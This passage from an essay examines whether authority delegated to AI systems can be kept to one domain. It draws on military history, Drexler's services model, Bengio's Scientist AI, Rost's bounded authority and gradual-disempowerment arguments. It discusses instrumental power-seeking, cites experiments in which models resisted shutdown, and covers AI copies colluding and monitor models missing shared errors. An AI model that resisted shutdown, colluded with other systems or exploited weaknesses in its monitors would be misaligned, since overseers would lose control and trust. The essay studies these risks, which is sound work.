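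Some rulers take the opposite approach and give their commanders a share of power. In *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, Meng and Paine argue that this helps explain why regimes founded by rebels tend to last. The leader had to trust the commanders during the war, and they have good reason to believe the leader's promises afterwards. But a principal who wants to confine an AI system to one domain can hardly secure its loyalty by sharing power over the others.

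### Who pays the army

The English Bill of Rights of 1689 made it illegal to keep a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. The law that allowed officers to discipline soldiers also expired after about a year unless Parliament renewed it, so an army that defied Parliament would soon have lacked both money and legal authority over its men.

Parliament had learned the limits of its power over army funding a generation earlier. In 1647, after the first civil war, it tried to disband much of its own army without paying the soldiers all they were owed. The army refused, occupied London and, in December 1648, expelled the members of Parliament who opposed it. The power to cut off funding restrains an army that expects to need the money next year, but may provoke one that can seize it now. Caesar in Gaul and the East India Company in Bengal had less to fear from their principals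 because they could raise revenue themselves.

Military governments also control their own budgets, and they are especially prone to coups. *coups and regimes* finds that they account for 5.6 per cent of country-years but more than 22 per cent of coup attempts. *Appendix C* suggests that this is because a junta cannot deprive the army of funds without weakening itself. But the officers in a junta have also already seen a coup succeed, so the budget may not be the main reason.

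An AI system needs no wages, but it needs electricity, working chips and, if it fights, fuel and ammunition. Cutting off the electricity would take effect much faster than withholding pay, if people still controlled the supply. Withholding spare parts would take months to have an effect, and the system might win before then with the weapons already in service.

### Soldiers who may refuse

*Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026) reports that high-ranking officers are the largest group among coup leaders. But a general needs the cooperation of troops to occupy a capital. In April 1961, four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle ordered soldiers over the radio not to obey them. Many conscripts heard him on their own transistor sets and refused to cooperate, and the revolt collapsed within days. In Moscow in August 1991,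 members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev failed after three days.

Soldiers do not reliably refuse to join a coup. Sulla's men followed him when his officers wouldn't. But a general has to allow for the possibility that his soldiers will refuse, and this may deter many coups that never appear in the data.

An AI delegate that commanded human soldiers would face the same obstacle, perhaps a greater one if they distrusted it. If it commanded drones and automated vehicles, far fewer people would be in a position to refuse. Suppose a coup needs twenty units, each with a one-in-ten chance of refusing. The chance that all twenty obey is only 12 per cent if they decide independently, but 90 per cent if copies of one model control them all and always reach the same decision. Human units aren't fully independent either,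 since soldiers watch what others do. De Gaulle's broadcast worked partly because everyone heard it at once.

The same change would help a human who wanted to misuse the force. A president or general who could give orders directly to machines would no longer need thousands of soldiers to agree. Developers could train the machines to refuse unlawful orders, but they would then be deciding in advance, through one training process, what each soldier now decides individually. Governments may not want that protection, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests.

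## Can an AI's abilities and aims be kept to one domain?

Generals and central bankers usually have abilities, grudges and ambitions that extend beyond the jobs a government gives them. Robert Clive, for example, went to India as a clerk for the East India Company and later commanded its troops and governed Bengal. An AI system might be narrower. If engineers could build one that understood only its own domain, or cared about nothing outside it, many of the lessons from the history of armies and trading companies might not apply.

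### Ability, aims and permission

A developer can try to limit what a system is able to do, what it aims at, or what it is permitted to do. Any one of these limits can hold while the other two fail, though people often treat them as the same. A freight system, for example, would have no right to set import quotas even if it were able to and aimed to.

Suppose the system is a timetabling program that has never processed any text about trade. A clerk has mistakenly given its account access to the quota register, and its designers scored it on how empty the ports were, so lower quotas would raise its score. Its aims and permissions are both too broad, but the quotas are safe because nothing in the program connects the register with the ports.

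Now suppose the ministry replaces the program with a general model that could draft a trade bill, and nobody corrects the clerk's mistake. If the model aims only to run this week's trains on time, it has no use for the register and leaves it alone.

Finally, suppose the general model does aim at emptier ports, but technicians have closed the account and the software rejects every command except those for signals and cranes. The model can't access the register, but it can still use the commands its mandate allows to unload imports slowly.

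All three limits make it harder for an AI delegate to seek influence, but they do less to stop ministers from deferring to it when it hasn't asked them to. Limiting its abilities helps most, because a trade minister can't get advice on quotas from a program that can only write timetables. None of the limits removes dependence, since an army that can move only by rail needs the trains no matter who or what runs them.

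### Giving a system small goals, or none

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposes getting the benefits of very advanced AI from a large collection of services, each performing a task such as translating a book or designing an engine. One service would develop new ones. The collection could therefore do whatever a single general agent could, without anyone having to build one.

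The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Drexler points out that a highly intelligent system could therefore have a small goal, just as it could have a terrible one. Google's translation system has no goal beyond the sentence it is translating, and making it more intelligent would not give it one. Gathering resources or protecting itself would be wasted effort in a task that soon ends. Drexler thinks that essentially all practical tasks are or can be limited in scope and duration, and that developers can train systems not to plan beyond them.

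This would exclude systems that combine an open-ended goal with wide access. Drexler's example is a system on the internet that learns by trial and error to maximise the money flowing into certain accounts. It might bet on a fall in share prices and then crash a power grid.

A railway is harder to fit into the scheme than a sentence, because running a railway never ends. The ministry could divide the work into small tasks, such as drawing up next week's timetable. A system with that task gains nothing from having more locomotives next year, or from closing a line this week to prevent a breakdown in March. Someone else therefore has to plan the repairs, and if that is another AI system with a ten-year horizon, that system now has the open-ended goal.

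Drexler also accepts that an economy of small services would, as a whole, tend to preserve itself, improve and acquire resources, because useful services survive and attract money. He calls these tendencies tropisms, like a plant's growth towards light, and says they do not amount to a will. That distinction will not reassure a government much, because governments deferred to the investors Lindblom described even though those investors had no common will.

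Drexler wrote before large language models became widely useful, and the leading companies have since concentrated on general agents. In his later essay *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, he still expects language models to serve as front ends to many task-focused systems.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, would remove an AI's goals altogether. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and "affordances" (ways of acting on the world), and that removing any one of these should prevent most ways of losing control. The paper proposes a "Scientist AI" that would keep the intelligence, have no goals, and act only by answering questions with probabilities. If asked whether closing a mountain line will leave a town without fuel, it might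 answer 4 per cent and give its reasons. It could also check the actions that another AI system proposes and block any whose probability of harm is too high.

Even a system without goals can affect what it predicts. A forecast that one party will win an election may change how people vote. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system to predict what would happen if it did not exist or had no effect, and withholding answers that would sway an election.

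Such a system would have little influence of its own by the replacement test. Two of them with the same evidence and starting assumptions should give nearly the same probability, so replacing one with the other would change few decisions. Where evidence is thin, though, the probability depends heavily on the starting assumptions, which somebody has to choose.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument that training would rarely produce a dangerous predictor. The argument relies on two design choices. The training data would label most text as a person's claim rather than as fact, so that the system learns to explain people's goals without adopting them. Training would also never reward an answer for its effects on the world.

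Training could still produce a dangerous system by accident, but the system would have to understate risks in a coordinated way across many answers. Suppose a disaster requires six such errors, and each has a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a training run. If the errors are independent, all six will appear together in about one run in a million. If they have a common cause, such as a learned habit of reassuring the user, the chance could be close to one in ten. The proof therefore assumes that dangerous patterns are rare to begin with and that training doesn't favour them.

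The argument doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data, or agents that people build around the predictor. The 2025 paper had already warned that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do and then doing it. The method for labelling the data is still only a list of requirements.

Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build the system, with $40 million from philanthropists. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the assumptions. In July 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing resources, according to LawZero (2026), and in September Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million, as LawZero announced. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that the system was still under construction in November.

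### Building specialists

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, wants systems that surpass people in particular fields. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he writes that nobody has a reassuring answer to how people would control a system designed to keep getting smarter than they are. Specialised systems with restricted autonomy should be easier to contain. This approach would exclude a system that improves itself without limit and acts freely in every field. Albergotti (2025) reports in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that Microsoft would give up some capability to keep human control.

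Suleyman's main example is medical diagnosis. Microsoft's system solved 85 per cent of a set of very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors solved about 20 per cent. But the system is specialised more in its task than in its abilities. It is an "orchestrator", software that leads a language model through the steps of a diagnosis, and it got its best results with o3, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. The same model could have advised a hospital on its budget. Suleyman also plans a companion that helps everybody learn, work and feel supported, which is hardly confined to one domain.

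Supporters of "Bounded AI" want to limit abilities. They conjecture that a system could provide the main benefits of superintelligence while being excellent at a few things and poor at others, including whatever it would need to escape control. A model for drug research has to know chemistry and biology, but it doesn't need the knowledge of politics that would help it persuade a minister. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is already specialized in this way. The approach would keep AI out of domains where mistakes could be catastrophic and people understand the risks poorly. That rules out giving AI responsibility for safety research as a whole, though not for every task within it.

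A government that wanted specialist AI for science could look to academic and government institutions. They produce most AI models for science, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, whereas companies dominate general-purpose AI.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the worst risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would let developers make a system strong in some of these respects if it stays weak in another. For example, a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a system that only answers questions can be general and highly intelligent if it is largely incapable of acting by itself.

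Aguirre would discourage the full combination through strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm even if nobody proves they were careless. Executives could face criminal charges in some cases. Developers could escape strict liability by showing their system was weak, narrow or passive, or that they could guarantee its safety. Governments would also cap the computation behind any model, initially at 10²⁷ operations.

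Aguirre admits that better algorithms could make the cap obsolete. In image recognition, the computation needed for a given performance has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that also held for the most advanced systems, after five years a model within the cap could perform as well as one that would originally have needed nearly 100 times as much computation.

The scheme is also lenient towards AI systems that only give advice. A passive system that could answer any question and advised every minister could avoid the strictest liability, although it might influence more decisions than an autonomous freight system would. Aguirre says that people should not delegate key decisions to such tools, but a minister can delegate them gradually and without admitting it.

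### Why specialists may lose

General models have often beaten specialized models at specialized tasks. In 2023, Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft compared GPT-4, a general model, with Med-PaLM 2, which Google had tuned for medicine. With carefully designed prompts, GPT-4 did better on all nine sets of medical questions. Drexler reports a similar pattern in translation. Google trained one network on 12 language pairs, and it came close to the best single-pair networks without being larger. Later multilingual systems did better.

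One reason is that work in one domain usually requires knowledge of others. A freight system can plan better with information about an upcoming strike vote by dockers, a neighbouring country's mobilisation or a change in the date of a public holiday. An AI that runs the state investment bank has to forecast demand, which depends on elections, wars and fashions. The Bounded AI conjecture is therefore much more plausible for predicting protein shapes than for managing an economy, where a system that left out politics would perform badly.

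Drexler argues that a system can have broad knowledge and a narrow task. A good translator needs to know about law, sport and jokes, but still only turns one text into another. Broad knowledge can even make a system safer by helping it predict what people would object to. This is a good answer to the fear that a knowledgeable system will develop ambitions. It helps less against leakage, because a system that holds every shipment record and can also discuss trade policy is a much more tempting adviser than one that only holds the records.

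Aguirre concedes that developers who push hard on autonomy, generality or intelligence tend to increase the other two. In particular, it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

Developers can still make narrow systems on purpose. Bengio and colleagues suggest training them on limited data or on the outputs of a larger, general model, a method called distillation. They also suggest restricting each system's actions to its specialty, such as driving a car or operating a laboratory robot.

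Confining a model to one domain is likely to reduce its performance somewhat. If a specialist moves 95 trainloads a day and a general model moves 100, the ministry gives up 5 per cent of its freight for a delegate that nobody can consult about anything else. A government might accept that loss, but a haulage company might be unable to if its rivals use the general model. Suleyman acknowledges the same difficulty on a larger scale, where developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster.

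### A narrow goal with no upper limit

A system whose goal lies in one domain may still act outside that domain to achieve it. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that, without special precautions, a robot built only to play chess would try to acquire more resources, copy itself to other machines and stop people from switching it off, because all of these would help it win more games. Researchers call such subgoals instrumental because the system pursues them only as means. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky making the same point in about 1990, using the example of a chess system that turns every available resource into chess-playing machinery.

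A freight system that aims to run as many punctual trains as possible would always benefit from more track, more electricity and a transport minister who favours railways. The goal "Run the 400 trains in this week's timetable" also concerns freight trains, but the system can finish it.

Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized part of Omohundro's argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Suppose a research system has completed an experiment. It can return its computers, which leads to one outcome, or keep them, which leaves it a choice of nine others. If its goal assigns random scores to the ten outcomes, each is equally likely to score highest, so a system that always chooses the highest-scoring outcome will keep the computers nine times in ten.

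The general theorem assumes that the system acts optimally in a simplified world that it can observe completely. The options available after keeping the computers must include a matching copy of those available after returning them, because the proof depends on this symmetry. For results like the one about the computers, the system must also value the distant future almost as much as the present. The theorem covers "most" goals in the sense of most ways of shuffling scores among the outcomes, which is not how developers choose goals. If the ministry scores the system only on completing the experiment, all ten outcomes have the same score and the system has no reason to keep the computers.

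Turner later warned against treating such results as evidence about the AI systems that people train. He argued in 2022 that rewards in training strengthen some kinds of behaviour but need not produce a system that tries to maximise reward. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also examined goals chosen at random. Gallow found that they favour preserving one's goals and keeping options open, but that they create no general bias towards acquiring resources.

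Bengio and colleagues take the danger more seriously. In a 2026 paper, they describe self-preservation and power-seeking as near-universal consequences of pursuing goals, and cite experiments in which models resisted shutdown when they had not finished a task. Drexler holds that only goals of indefinite scope and duration have these consequences.

Both sides expect trouble from open-ended goals. They disagree mostly about whether developers can reliably give a capable system a limited goal instead. The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues describes how a system can learn a goal that fits everything it did in training but departs from the intended one in use. A freight system that met its timetable every week in testing might have learned either to finish the timetable or to maximise traffic. Tests would not show which if the system never had the chance to acquire more track.

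### When overseers cannot judge the delegate

If a government can't be sure of limiting a system's abilities or aims, it has to rely on limiting what the system is permitted to do. The treaty-checking system that Rost imagines is the extreme case of this. Rost calls such an arrangement "bounded superintelligent authority" and defines it by five conditions.

1. An AI system far more capable than any person or institution, across many matters of government, has a defined role in a structure with several levels of authority.
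2. The constitution limits its authority to a specified domain.
3. National, regional and local institutions keep full authority over everything else.
4. The constitution gives human institutions ways to constrain, suspend, replace or abolish the role.
5. The arrangement needs regular reauthorisation.

The first condition rules out any limit on ability, and Rost assumes that the problem of aims does not arise. The other four conditions limit what the AI is permitted to do, and they are stricter than the limits most central banks work under.

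Limits like these can work when overseers are able to disagree with the expert. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime. The court required warnings about the program's limitations and barred judges from letting its score determine a sentence. Judges can follow that rule because they can also read the file and form their own view.

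Human institutions also benefit from several checks that fail at different times. A central bank may explain its reasoning badly, but its governor still has to answer questions in parliament, and the government can appoint someone else when the governor's term ends. Rost argues that these checks would fail together if the delegate were far more capable than its overseers. The overseers couldn't follow the system's published reasoning or evaluate its answers to their questions, and they wouldn't know when to impose a penalty, even if the system couldn't evade it.

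Suppose each of three checks misses one bad decision in five. If they fail independently, all three will miss only 8 of every 1,000 bad decisions. But if all three rely on the same officials understanding the decision, and those officials fail to understand one in five, all three checks will miss the same 200, and so would a fourth that relied on those officials.

Rost finds the same weakness in two broader requirements of democratic government, that citizens can assess the reasons for the power others exercise over them and that they can contest its use. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree if someone has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it. On this view, even a perfectly kind system would dominate people who had no effective way to challenge it. Those people would also struggle to stop its mandate from growing by any of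 Rost's three routes.

People can sometimes judge results without understanding the reasoning behind them. A passenger can see that a train is late without knowing how a timetable works. Rost accepts that a good record could justify some authority, but only if people can compare it with what would have happened otherwise. A highly capable system might change the situation so much that nobody could make the comparison, or influence the measures people use to judge it. This worry is stronger for a system that prevents wars than for one that runs trains, because people can't count the wars it prevented.

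Rost also distinguishes reasoning that people cannot inspect from reasoning that they could not follow even if they inspected all of it. Better tools might solve the first problem. Rost says his assessment would change substantially if that were the only problem.

An obvious objection is that Rost built the result into the argument. He took his tests from theories of democracy that require citizens to understand their rulers, then applied them to a ruler he had defined as beyond human understanding. Rost replies that the tests give varied results for existing institutions, whereas rigged tests would have failed them all. Central banks largely pass the accountability test, while algorithms used in sentencing partly fail the legitimacy test. Rost also openly accepts the democratic commitments behind the tests, and asks whether each failure is the fault of the imagined system or of the theory.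 In his view, part of the result is the discovery that these theories depend on rulers and ruled having roughly comparable minds.

The first reply shows that the tests can distinguish between institutions, but not that a superintelligent system ever had a chance of passing the ones that require understanding. Rost's result is best read as a conditional: if overseers cannot tell the delegate's good decisions from its bad ones, having many checks will not protect them. A government can test whether its overseers can tell the difference for a particular delegate. It could put ten serious faults into 100 freight plans and count how many its inspectors find. The three checks in the freight law can protect the ministry if the inspectors find nine faults, but offer little protection if they find only one.

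## Several limited delegations held at once

Suppose the inspectors find nine out of ten faults in one AI system, and other inspectors do equally well with two more systems in two other domains. The government then has good reason to trust each system in its own domain. It may still have delegated too much authority if the same decision depends on all three.

A government that wants to help a flooded region might delegate finance to one AI system, supply to another, and information, such as maps and forecasts, to a third. It can act if any two of them support it. It can hire foreign lorries with money and information, or send what its own warehouses hold with supplies and information. With money and supplies, it can send food to every town without knowing which towns need it.

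None of the three delegates has a veto, because the government can always turn to the other two. But if one system runs both finance and supply, its refusal leaves the government with only the maps delegate, whose support is not enough to act on. The Shapley–Shubik index, a standard measure of voting power, is the share of cases in which a delegate's support is what makes action possible, if the delegates declare their support in random order. Three separate delegates each score a third. A system that holds two of the three domains scores one, which is all of the power, and the remaining delegate scores zero.

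More generally, if a government needs k of n domains to act, a delegate gets a veto once it holds more than n − k of them. If the government needs seven of ten domains, for example, a delegate can hold three without a veto but gets one with the fourth. The fourth may be the most routine of the ten, and officials who review only that delegation would have no reason to object.

Real domains differ in importance, and ministers can often improvise. Still, the arithmetic helps explain why the dispersed influence Dahl found in New Haven protects people, and how a government could lose that protection through a series of sensible appointments.

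### Three copies of one model

A government might try to avoid the problem by appointing three systems, but buy three copies of the same model because that is cheapest. Whether the copies act as three delegates or one depends on the question they face.

Copies of the same AI can disagree because they have different instructions, records and permissions. The copy that must balance the budget, for example, may resist paying for lorries that the supply copy requests. But their instructions may not cover some questions, such as whether a village that floods every few years is worth rebuilding. The copies then fall back on the same training, and on that question they are in effect a single holder of all three domains. They are also a single holder if they can agree on a plan among themselves, or if their supplier can change all of them with one update.

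If each of three systems has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least two refuse is 2.8 per cent if they decide independently and 10 per cent if they always decide alike.

Testing the delegates one at a time can miss this. Suppose all three copies would refuse to help the village. If the government replaces one with a willing system, the other two still block the relief, so by the replacement test that copy had no influence. The same is true of each of the others. The government would discover that its choice of model had determined whether the village got help only if it replaced at least two copies at once.

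The law could also treat such systems as a single accountable entity, much as it treats a company. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) recommends this for coordinated groups of AI agents. That would cover copies that plan together, but it is less clear that it would cover copies that act alike without communicating. Competition law has long had the same difficulty with firms that raise prices in parallel without agreeing to.

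### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a related argument about whole societies. The argument goes beyond leakage, because people can lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any particular delegate gaining it.

The argument starts from the claim that these systems serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also serve people because they depend on human participation. Firms need workers, who spend their wages as customers. Ideas spread through human minds, so an ideology that ruins its believers tends to die out with them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

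If AI can do this work better or more cheaply, people are no longer needed for it. Firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that don't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes a hypothetical company board that overrules its AI systems and sees the share price collapse because the AI's strategy was better. All this can happen without anyone planning it, even if every AI system follows its instructions. But a state that lives on taxes from AI companies loses less by ignoring its citizens. Human police may also refuse to use force against a crowd that includes their relatives, and replacing them with machines removes that restraint.

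Using the state to repair harm in the economy can create a new risk in politics. Suppose wages disappear and parliament pays everyone an income from a tax on AI companies. People can eat, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on their work, and they have little except their votes to protect the payments. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden". They see the same risk in asking the state to protect culture from harmful AI content, since a government that decides what people may see gains power over how they vote.

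The evidence for this argument concerns the past and present. Kulveit and colleagues report that about 60 per cent of American GDP goes to labour, a share they describe as stable for over a century, and that consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP. These figures show that people matter a great deal to the economy today, but not that this is why it serves them. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry as an example of influence crossing from one system to another, since it spent decades using its money to sway legislation and public attitudes.

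Their evidence about the state is more disputed. They point to rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar income and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. But Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to lead to dictatorship. Norway relies heavily on its oil fund and is still a democracy, although it was one before it found oil.

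The rest is forecast, including the claims that AI will replace people in nearly every role, that competition will defeat attempts to keep people involved, and that people will never recover their influence. No past case can test these claims, because no economy or state has run without people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests looking for an earlier stage, in which people compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If such teams win business while producing work that departs from human values, the drift could begin well before AI systems work alone.

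*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it, so dependence on AI isn't enough by itself. Several delegations can meet this test together even if none of them would alone. Say the government has a plan for taking back each of its three domains. The supply plan relies on the finance system to pay a temporary crew, the finance plan relies on the information system for the accounts, and the information plan relies on the supply system to deliver fuel and equipment to the old records office. Each plan works if only its own system fails, but none works if the government has to withdraw all three systems in the same week, as it would want to do if it discovered a fault they shared.

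### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

The researcher Tom Davidson objected in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that the convincing versions of the argument turn into one of two more familiar dangers, either AI systems that don't do what people want or a few people ending up with the power. He argued that if wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human and can have AI invest it for them. The leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies could ask honest AI advisers where events were heading, and there are few enough of them to reach a deal. Davidson guessed that if developers solved the technical problem of making AI systems do what people want, known as alignment, everyone losing power would be ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

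One of the paper's authors replied that owning capital protects people only while the state enforces their property rights. Davidson pointed out that this is already true. But as another participant said, people who lose their savings today can still work, and without a wage to fall back on they may starve.

The author also doubted that formal control would remain real control. For example, Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, though the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. A commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power gradually and quietly, since Charles I fought Parliament before he was executed and James II lost his throne in a revolution. The example is weaker than it looks because this history is closer to open seizure than to leakage.

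The most important disagreement is about whether the economy, culture and the state would weaken or support one another. Another co-author complained that Davidson had mostly considered the three separately, when the main concern in the paper is that they weaken one another. Davidson asked why they wouldn't support one another, given that they start in reasonable condition. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a similar objection from sociology. In gradual scenarios, Jedlička argues, feedback only makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects people to organise, resist and perhaps reverse course, possibly before advanced AI arrives, because they react to what they think is coming.

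History supports Jedlička on this, but people need leverage to resist. Dockers can strike against automation while the port still needs them. Ten years later they may have a much better case but no way to press it. This also weakens Davidson's suggestion that people could deal with the problem as it emerges, since the evidence may become clear only after they have lost much of their leverage. For a parliament deciding whether to delegate a fourth domain, it makes little difference whether the power it loses would go to AI systems or to the few people who own them.

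### Sealing off a market

If trouble in one domain can spread to others, an obvious response is to separate them with a boundary. Tomašev and colleagues consider such boundaries for markets in which AI agents trade with one another, which they call sandbox economies. A sandbox's permeability is how much events inside it and events in the human economy can affect each other. They expect that, without deliberate design, a vast and highly permeable agent economy will emerge.

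They worry about something like the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped to send American share prices plunging within minutes. To limit contagion, the agents could trade in their own currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. AI overseers would flag suspicious trades. Other automated systems could freeze accounts while gathering evidence, and people would judge the hardest cases. Tomašev and colleagues recommend small trials first, for instance on a university campus's energy grid.

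Suppose freight companies' AI agents bid for places on the railway in tokens, and the ministry caps exchanges into euros at €1 million a day. If a faulty bidding strategy halves the value of €200 million in tokens within an hour, the cap prevents a rush to turn them into euros. But the tokens also decide which trains run, so a hospital may still miss its delivery. The separate currency restricts the flow of resources out of the railway, but it doesn't reduce the hospital's dependence on the railway or affect what ministers infer from the agents' bids.

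Closing every channel would deprive the government of the market's benefits. In the paper's words, "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless", because simulated trains can't deliver food. A sealed market is good for testing agents before they do real work, and Tomašev and colleagues think riskier sectors may require such tests. After testing, the government has to choose how much of the market's benefits to give up. If people must approve every trade that affects a real train but can review only three in ten, the ministry loses most of what it hoped to gain from the agents' speed.

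It can't make this choice alone, either. Permeability depends on what everybody does, so a ministry that carefully isolates its freight agents gains little if the banks and warehouses it deals with let theirs trade freely. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that the more value any limit on AI sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it.

### Delegates that watch one another

Giving each domain to a different AI system, and having the systems check one another, would keep more of the benefits. But the checks can give one system the veto that dividing the domains was meant to prevent. Suppose the information system may suspend the finance system if it suspects fraud. It could then withhold its own support and also stop the money, leaving the government with only one of the three domains.

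An AI system that monitors others but can only report to people has no veto, though people may read its report too late. A compromise is to let it suspend another system for an hour, after which the suspension ends unless an official renews it.

Watching also works only if the watcher notices mistakes the delegate misses, and different models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

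The same researchers simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same kind of job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of the applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3 per cent if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of the overlap in rejections was no doubt deserved, since some applicants suited the job badly. Any one employer's delegation looks harmless because a rejected applicant can try the next employer, but using many models protected the suitable applicants much less than the number of employers would suggest.

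A government that wants a watcher therefore has to choose between a strong one, which is likely to share more of a strong delegate's mistakes, and a weak one, which will raise alarms about some of the delegate's best decisions. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, it overrated less accurate models because it passed the mistakes it shared with them. It also underrated more accurate models because it marked down their correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

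*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports that on 568 forecasting questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Spiro concludes that the three are in effect "a single oracle with noise". But the measure exaggerates how alike they are. If two forecasters each tossed their own coin to choose between 30 and 70 per cent on every question, and half the events happened, their errors would correlate at about 0.86. Both forecasts would be too low whenever an event happened and too high whenever it didn't. A high correlation can therefore arise simply because neither forecaster predicts well.

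Better measures compare the number of mistakes two models share with the number expected if they had no special link. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) estimates that expected number partly from how often other models give the same wrong answer, so that an error common to all models doesn't count as a link between two of them. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude models share confident errors. The test was small, though, and one comparison used only 12 questions and was not statistically significant.

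These adjustments help a government decide whether two models are unusually similar. They can mislead it about safety, because a second model won't protect it from problems that every model gets wrong. The government most needs to know how many of the delegate's own mistakes the watcher catches. A watcher might find 90 of 100 faults that inspectors planted in freight plans, but only 8 of 20 that the freight system made itself.

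Buying AI systems from different suppliers does little to guarantee that the systems are independent. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. To help buyers judge independence, suppliers would have to disclose whether they trained on the same data or on each other's outputs, and whether their systems run in the same data centres. Even with complete disclosure, buyers still couldn't know how two systems would behave in a new situation, or whether they would help each other break the rules.

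Human inspectors can test for shared mistakes by checking a random sample of decisions from scratch, without seeing either system's verdict. Checking only the decisions that the watcher has flagged would leave out everything that both systems missed. If the two systems share a serious mistake in one decision in 1,000, the inspectors would need to check about 3,000 decisions to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such mistake. The government would therefore still need to employ people who can judge a freight plan without help from AI.

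## What keeps a delegate within its limits

Checking a delegate's work is different from confining its influence. Even if inspectors catch every fault in a freight plan, the trade minister can still ask the freight system which quotas to set. The fourth premise of the argument for leakage is that existing limits fail to confine influence. Legislators, courts and engineers have tried several methods, and each blocks some of the three channels (resources, information and dependence) but leaves others open.

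### Blocked exchanges

Michael Walzer's *Spheres of Justice* (1983) distinguishes monopoly from dominance. A person has a monopoly when they hold most of a good within its own sphere, such as money in the market. A good is dominant when holding it also brings goods from other spheres, as when wealth buys better schooling or public office. Walzer wanted governments to attack dominance, and he would accept inequality within each sphere as long as it stayed there. A review in *Radical Philosophy* explains that keeping everyone's share of a good equal would require continual state intervention, because new monopolies would keep forming.

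The freight system has a monopoly on freight, which would not be wrong in itself under Walzer's theory. But the army defers to the system because it has no other way to move its tanks. When influence comes from dependence, the monopoly causes the dominance, and a government may have to break up the monopoly to end the dominance.

Walzer's remedy is the blocked exchange, a rule that money may not buy certain things, such as votes, court verdicts or exemption from military service. Such rules have had mixed success in blocking the resource channel. Bribing voters had been illegal in Britain for more than a century when parliament made voting secret in 1872. After that, a candidate who paid for a vote could no longer check that he had received it. Bribery was still common at the 1880 election, and it declined sharply only after an 1883 law capped candidates' spending and stiffened the penalties.

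A government could apply the idea behind the secret ballot to an AI delegate. If the freight system is given each container's weight, destination and deadline but not its owner, it can't single out the trade ministry's goods for delay after a disagreement about quotas. But it also can't move a hospital's containers to the front unless an official marks them as urgent. And a system that processes millions of shipments may be able to work out who owns them.

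The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in The New York Review of Books that wealth influences politics mostly by buying television time, not votes. A candidate who buys an advertisement makes an ordinary purchase, though it may decide an election. Similarly, ministers can rely on the freight system's forecasts without making any exchange that the law could forbid.

### Expertise that arrives by invitation

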